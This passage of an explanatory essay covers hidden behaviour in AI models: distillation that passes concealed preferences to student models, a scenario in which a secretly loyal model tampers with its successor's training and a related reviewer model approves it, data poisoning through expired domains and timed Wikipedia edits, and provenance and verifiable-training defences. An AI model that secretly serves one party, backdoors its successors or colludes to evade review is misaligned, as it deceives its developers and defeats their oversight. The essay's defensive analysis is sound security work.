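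The comparison would be much weaker than Wheeler's, in which the two results should match exactly. Training data do not specify one correct answer to every prompt, so two students without hidden behaviour will still have different weights and answer many questions differently. A mismatch would therefore not be suspicious, and the developers could find a hidden preference for owls only if they thought to ask about animals.

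An unrelated base model may be more useful for preventing inheritance than for detecting it. The failed transfers from GPT-4.1 to Qwen and from Qwen to Nemotron suggest that changing the base model can block a signal that depends on shared weights. The change cannot block behaviour that the data would teach any model, just as Wheeler's method cannot detect a backdoor written openly into the source code.

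Training data can pass on a hidden preference without looking suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model that secretly favoured a person, country or religion to write short, ordinary-looking answers, then removed every reference to the favoured subject that they could detect. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still picked up the preference when trained on answers from Gemma 3. In a further test with Ronald Reagan as the subject, the attack succeeded 96% of the time with a Qwen student model, 74% with a Llama student and 6% with a newer Gemma. Students trained on clean data scored zero.

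Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, including having another model rewrite every answer, and none reliably stopped the transfer. A classifier trained on labelled examples correctly identified which of five data sets an answer came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The preference was apparently spread thinly over thousands of answers.

Unless stated otherwise, all the training answers in these experiments came from the biased teacher. Whether the bias passed to the student depended on the share of biased answers in the data rather than their number, unlike in the 250-document study. Developers could therefore weaken the effect by mixing in data from other sources. They could also use several unrelated teachers, although models from different companies may be less independent than they seem, because they learn from many of the same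 web pages and sometimes from one another's output.

### When AI systems build their successors

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that an AI system could also pass on a concealed loyalty deliberately. In their scenario, somebody with enough access trains a model to secretly serve one person or group, and the company then uses that model for much of its research. While preparing data, writing training code or checking results, the model tampers with its successor to give it the same loyalty. Each successor does the same to the next, so the person who started this would need access only once.

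A model that inserted its hidden behaviour into its successor would be closer to Thompson's trojan than anything in the distillation experiments, because each generation would reinsert the behaviour at full strength. It could also be more robust than the trojan, because a capable model could adapt to rewritten code that the trojan would have failed to recognise.

Models have a growing opportunity to pass hidden behaviour to their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026. This is the company's own figure, and it does not show how much of that code affects training or how carefully people review it.

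A model could also influence its successor without writing any of its training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a model with a hidden instruction scores existing examples, and researchers use the scores to select training data. Training on the selected examples can pass on a trait. A biased grader could have a similar effect even if every example it approved looked harmless.

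Critics have questioned whether anyone could create such a loyalty. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that it is probably harder to instil than a simple backdoor, because the model has to work out what would serve its principal in situations it has never met. A commenter replies that this is easy, since a model already knows what a well-known organisation wants and could follow a one-sentence instruction to help it. This is persuasive about whether a model could understand its principal's interests, but less convincing about whether the loyalty would last. Developers can delete an instruction in a prompt, while a trained loyalty has to survive later training and stay hidden.

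Another objection, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, is that language models lack the continuity of a person, so "loyalty" may be the wrong word. That is a reason to use the term carefully, but the argument doesn't require a lasting personality, only a model that reliably favours the same party whenever it works on a successor.

The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* states that researchers can already train open models to have secret loyalties that black-box audits miss. It also mentions a released model that regularly looked up one person's views before answering some political questions. This is weaker evidence, because people noticed the behaviour and it may not have been intended. In neither case did a model pass a loyalty to its successor.

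A hidden loyalty can only persist across models if each one tampers with its successor, which gives reviewers repeated chances to catch it. If they had a 20% chance of noticing the tampering in each generation, they would have about a 67% chance of catching it within five. They would also know where to look, because the model has to tamper with the data, code or grades that shape its successor. Testers could give the model this kind of work and examine the results, though it might recognise the test.

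That estimate depends on each review being independent. If the company uses the same model, or a closely related one, to review the training code, the reviewer may share the loyalty and approve the tampering every time. The company could reduce this risk by having people and an unrelated model review the same changes.

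## Records of origin for models: signatures, training data and repeated training runs

A model may have picked up hidden behaviour from a poisoned web page, a biased teacher model or an altered compiler. An investigator who suspects this needs to know what went into the model. Provenance records list this for ordinary software, and developers have begun to keep similar records for models. The simplest is a signature on the finished weights. A fuller record also covers the training data, and the most demanding kind lets outsiders repeat the training and compare the results.

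### Signed weights

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, announced a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The publisher's software hashes every file that belongs to the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It then signs a list of the hashes. The user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and verifies the signature.

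Publishers can sign a model with their own private key or use Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to the publisher's account. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log, so a publisher could notice a signature someone else made in its name.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs each model uploaded to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. In March 2026, OpenSSF (2026) announced new groups to work on records of a model's whole history. But signing is still far from universal. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many repositories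 offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from, and that a model described as trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another.

A user who had the developer's signed files could have detected the altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested, because their hashes would not have matched the signed list. But as with ordinary software, a signature doesn't show how the model behaves, so a signed sleeper agent would pass verification.

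A signature also gives little information about training. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to an internet standards body that Sigstore's signatures do not cover the origin of the training data. A publisher can include a dataset among the signed files, but that shows only that the publisher signed the dataset and the model together, not that the model was trained on that dataset.

### Compressed copies

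Many people download and run a *quantised* copy of a model instead of the file its developer signed. Somebody, usually not the developer, has rounded the weights in this copy to fewer digits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The developer's signature does not apply to the copy, and a signature by whoever made the copy shows only who made it.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how many of these copies outsiders could check by repeating the compression. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, and could assess 198. For 148 of them, the original weights and the other data used in the compression were available. None recorded the software environment used to make the copy, and the format has no field for it. Outsiders could therefore verify none of the copies by the strict standard of a complete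 record.

Even a complete record of a model's origin would not rule out every attack. An attacker can design full-precision weights that behave well until compressing them triggers malicious behavior. Anyone who repeated the compression honestly would get the same malicious file, so the matching result would not expose the attack.

### Training data that changes after collection

Some image datasets are too large or too legally risky to distribute as files. Their maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and each user downloads the images separately. LAION-400M, with about 408 million images, works this way.

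Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the list stays the same while the images can change. Website owners rent their domain names, and if one stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put a different picture at the old address. Later users of the list will download the new picture with the original caption.

Expired domains hosted 0.71% of LAION-400M's images. An attacker who bought the domains with the most images per dollar could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. A newer dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release in August 2022, because its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some domains had already expired. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

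Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still downloaded these lists by buying six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recording the requests. They sent back only error messages, but counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a local copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

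Text datasets have a related weakness. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The copying program visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before the program reached it. The edit would stay in that copy even if a volunteer quickly removed it from the website.

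Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison the data. They found no such case. One domain matched the pattern they were looking for, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

Hashes are a partial remedy. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image next to its address, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches. Six of the ten datasets adopted this after the researchers warned their maintainers. However, websites often resize or re-encode images for harmless reasons, which also changes the hash. Within about nine months, 183 million of the images in LAION-400M, about 45% of the dataset, had changed noticeably, and a strict check would have discarded at least those.

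A hash also cannot detect poisoned data that was already present when the maintainer calculated it. An attacker who publishes 250 poisoned pages before a developer collects them does not need to change anything afterwards. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting before finalizing the copy so that trusted moderators' corrections could be included.

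### Publishing the data, or a summary of it

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) avoids the problem of changing web pages by publishing the text itself. Its OLMo 3 models, released in November 2025, come with their weights, training data and training code.

A record of the training data helps most when an investigator already has a suspicion. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, but a computer can search them for a particular phrase. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner extracts possible triggers from a model's weights. An investigator with the training data could search it for each candidate and trace the documents that contain it to their sources.

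Most companies publish much less. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, although models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and, for pages they collected from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can give a shorter list. The summary is useful to a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer used its articles, but it would be of little use against poisoning, because an obscure website with 250 poisoned pages would almost certainly fall outside the top 10%.

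Both kinds of publication also depend on the developer's honesty. A dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset but train on it plus 250 other documents. To detect this, somebody would have to repeat the training, or at least check parts of it.

### Why two training runs differ

Repeating a training run with the same code and data normally gives slightly different weights. One reason is how computers add. They store most numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a limited number of digits. The common 64-bit form keeps about 16. Near 10¹⁶ it can represent only even whole numbers, so when a computer adds 1 to −10¹⁶, it rounds the answer back to −10¹⁶. The result of a longer sum then depends on the order of the additions:

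(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0

Training mostly uses 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, which keep only two to seven significant digits. GPUs, the chips that do the work, add thousands of these numbers in parallel, and different types of GPU group them differently, which can change how the sum is rounded. A difference in the last digit then affects the next update of the weights, and runs on different types of GPU gradually diverge.

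Chips can also calculate a × b + c in two ways. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. If the chip rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If it uses a *fused* operation, which rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0001.

This choice was one of the details missing when Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild quantised files from four repositories. With only the information the publishers had given, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files. Once they supplied the right setting for fused operations and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on Intel-type processors and five of eight on ARM processors.

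Liu and Tsai rely on exact matches because a close match can conceal tampering. They found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion, could pass unnoticed among harmless rounding differences. Their statistical test also missed a small, carefully targeted change.

### Checking a training run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for evidence of what a model was trained on that did not require repeating the training run exactly. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has not seen. If a developer saves copies of the model during training, a verifier can test whether each copy shows this effect for the data the developer claims to have used at that point.

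Choi and colleagues also require the developer to commit in advance to the *seed*, a number from which a program generates all the random numbers in the run. This prevents the developer from choosing convenient random numbers later. It would also make it harder to plant the backdoor in random Fourier features, if the verifier can regenerate the numbers from the seed.

The methods caught a wide variety of attacks in their experiments. But as Liu and Sharma (2026) argue in *Training Witnesses*, the overfitting test is better at confirming that declared data were present than at ruling out additional data. This weakness is serious if a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor.

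An exact repeat of the training run would detect the additional documents. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved exact repeats across three types of NVIDIA GPU by calculating with extra digits and rounding the intermediate results. If one GPU gets 2.3400001 and another 2.3399999, both round to 2.34. A value near a rounding boundary, such as 2.345, could still round up on one GPU and down on the other, so the trainer records which way it rounded such values and the auditor rounds them the same way. Their largest model was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

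*Verde* (2025) has at least two trainers perform the same run. If their results differ, the protocol settles the dispute by having them repeat only small segments of the training. So that honest trainers get the same results, *Verde* introduced RepOps, a library that performs each calculation in the same order on every chip. Because two parties do the work, the protocol takes at least twice as much computation as ordinary training, but less than ten times as much.

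The company Gensyn has since used RepOps to train a larger language model, with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). Gensyn fixed the order of the training documents, the random numbers and the order of addition in every sum, including sums that combined results from several machines. It published the data, a hash of the model's state after each of the 80,957 updates, and a copy of the model every 100 updates. An auditor can repeat a single update on one computer, even one with a different type of chip, and should get exactly the published hash.

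Training took 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and ran about five times slower than optimised ordinary training would have. Partly for this reason, Gensyn used only a tenth as much data as Ai2 had used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, and Open-1B did worse on most tests. Engineers had to restart the run several times, and they checked that it had resumed correctly by comparing the hashes of the repeated updates with the earlier ones. Gensyn made these checks itself, but the value of the method depends on outsiders doing the same.

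One H100 would need more than three and a half years to repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to check a few updates each. How many updates they need to check depends on how an attacker spreads undeclared documents across the run. If a dishonest trainer put one such document into each of 250 updates, auditors who checked 1,000 random updates would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But each update of Open-1B used several million tokens, enough to hold all 250 documents. If the trainer put them all into a single update, the auditors' chance would fall to about 1.2%. It is not known whether putting them all in one update would create a lasting backdoor, but auditors would have to check every update to rule it out.

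They would also all rely on the RepOps library, which Gensyn calls proprietary. A fault or trojan in it could affect the original run and every repeat in the same way. A second library, written to do the calculations in the same order, would serve much the same purpose as Wheeler's second compiler.

### Cheaper records and mathematical proofs

Liu and Sharma reduce the overhead by keeping a record during training instead of making every calculation repeatable on other hardware. After each update, their software calculates a small fingerprint of the weights and adds it to a chain of signed records. It also repeats a random selection of updates. They prove that a change to the weights either shows up in the fingerprint or must affect a great many weights, which makes repeating an update more likely to reveal it. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long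 and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

This requires far fewer resources than Open-1B's method, but the practical version offers a weaker guarantee because the program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. A determined trainer with full control of the machine has a strong incentive to try.

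A *zero-knowledge proof* could remove the need to trust such a program. It is data that lets others check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the inputs. A company could use one to prove that it had trained a model on particular data while keeping the data secret. Liu and Sharma consider these proofs too slow for large models, and cite a system that takes a little under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

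*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training update from proofs that cover only the finished model, which take less computation. A proof of the second kind can show that the model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation it requires does not grow with the length of training. But like any other test on chosen inputs, it would miss a backdoor unless the auditor happened to include the trigger.

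### Rebuilding a compiler and retraining a model

A developer can rebuild a C compiler on an ordinary desktop computer within a few hours. Dozens of people can do so independently, and anyone whose build doesn't match can change one setting and try again the same afternoon.

Each repeat of the Open-1B run would take about 32,000 GPU-hours and cost $64,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The amount of arithmetic in training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on six trillion tokens, about the scale of the largest OLMo 3, would need around 300 times as much arithmetic. The same 48 GPUs would take nearly 23 years to train it at Open-1B's speed. The most capable commercial models are probably much larger still, and their developers keep most of the training data secret.

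Reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, adds another difficulty because an agent may use websites or other programs that have changed by the time an auditor repeats the run. The developer would have to save everything the model wrote and received. Auditors could then check selected updates, as with Open-1B, but only if the developer designed the run to be repeatable, which cannot be done after the model has been trained.

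### What a perfect record would miss

An exact repeat of a training run confirms that the published data and code produced the weights, but it also reproduces any poison in the data. Donaghy and colleagues took about 80% of their training data from the web and relied on filters that other projects had applied. If somebody had planted 250 malicious documents in that web data, every auditor who repeated the run would get the same poisoned model, and the hashes would match.

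Repeating a training run also reproduces its mistakes. In an early version of the Open-1B run, the signal used to adjust the weights grew steadily for no obvious reason. The engineers noticed this because they were watching how the training behaved, and they found that their own code was returning zeros for part of the network. An auditor who repeated the run exactly would have repeated the fault.

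Odd behaviour can arise without an attacker or a faulty line of code. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that certain strings, which became known as *glitch tokens*, made OpenAI's GPT models respond strangely. When they asked one version of GPT-3 to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

The likely explanation lies in the tokenizer. Developers build it before they train the model, by assigning tokens to pieces of text that occur often. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was the username of a prolific Reddit user, and it apparently occurred often in the text used to build the tokenizer but hardly ever in the text used to train the model. The model therefore had a token for the name but almost no examples from which to learn how to use it.

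From the outside, this looks much like a backdoor, because a rare string sets off behaviour that ordinary tests would not reveal. But nobody chose the string or the response, so an investigator who looked for a malicious document or a suspicious code change would find nothing. Neither a valid signature nor an exact repeat of the training would have prevented it.

The problem extended beyond a few usernames. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from seven well-known language models and three commercial ones. *GlitchProber* (2024) found that these tokens produce abnormal values inside a model, and used this to search a vocabulary in 40% less time than earlier methods. Adjusting the internal values repaired some of the faulty responses. Researchers are still working on repairs, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) splits the affected text into different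 tokens without changing the weights.

Glitch tokens are easier to find than a trigger designed to be hard to guess. Open-1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a tester who asked the model to repeat one token a second could try them all in about 36 hours. With access to the training data, a program could also count how often each token occurred and list those that rarely appeared.

Counting is much less useful for longer phrases. The same vocabulary gives more than 16 billion possible pairs of tokens, and many never occur in the training data. A model usually handles new combinations sensibly, so a phrase's absence from the data is not a sign that the model will respond to it oddly.
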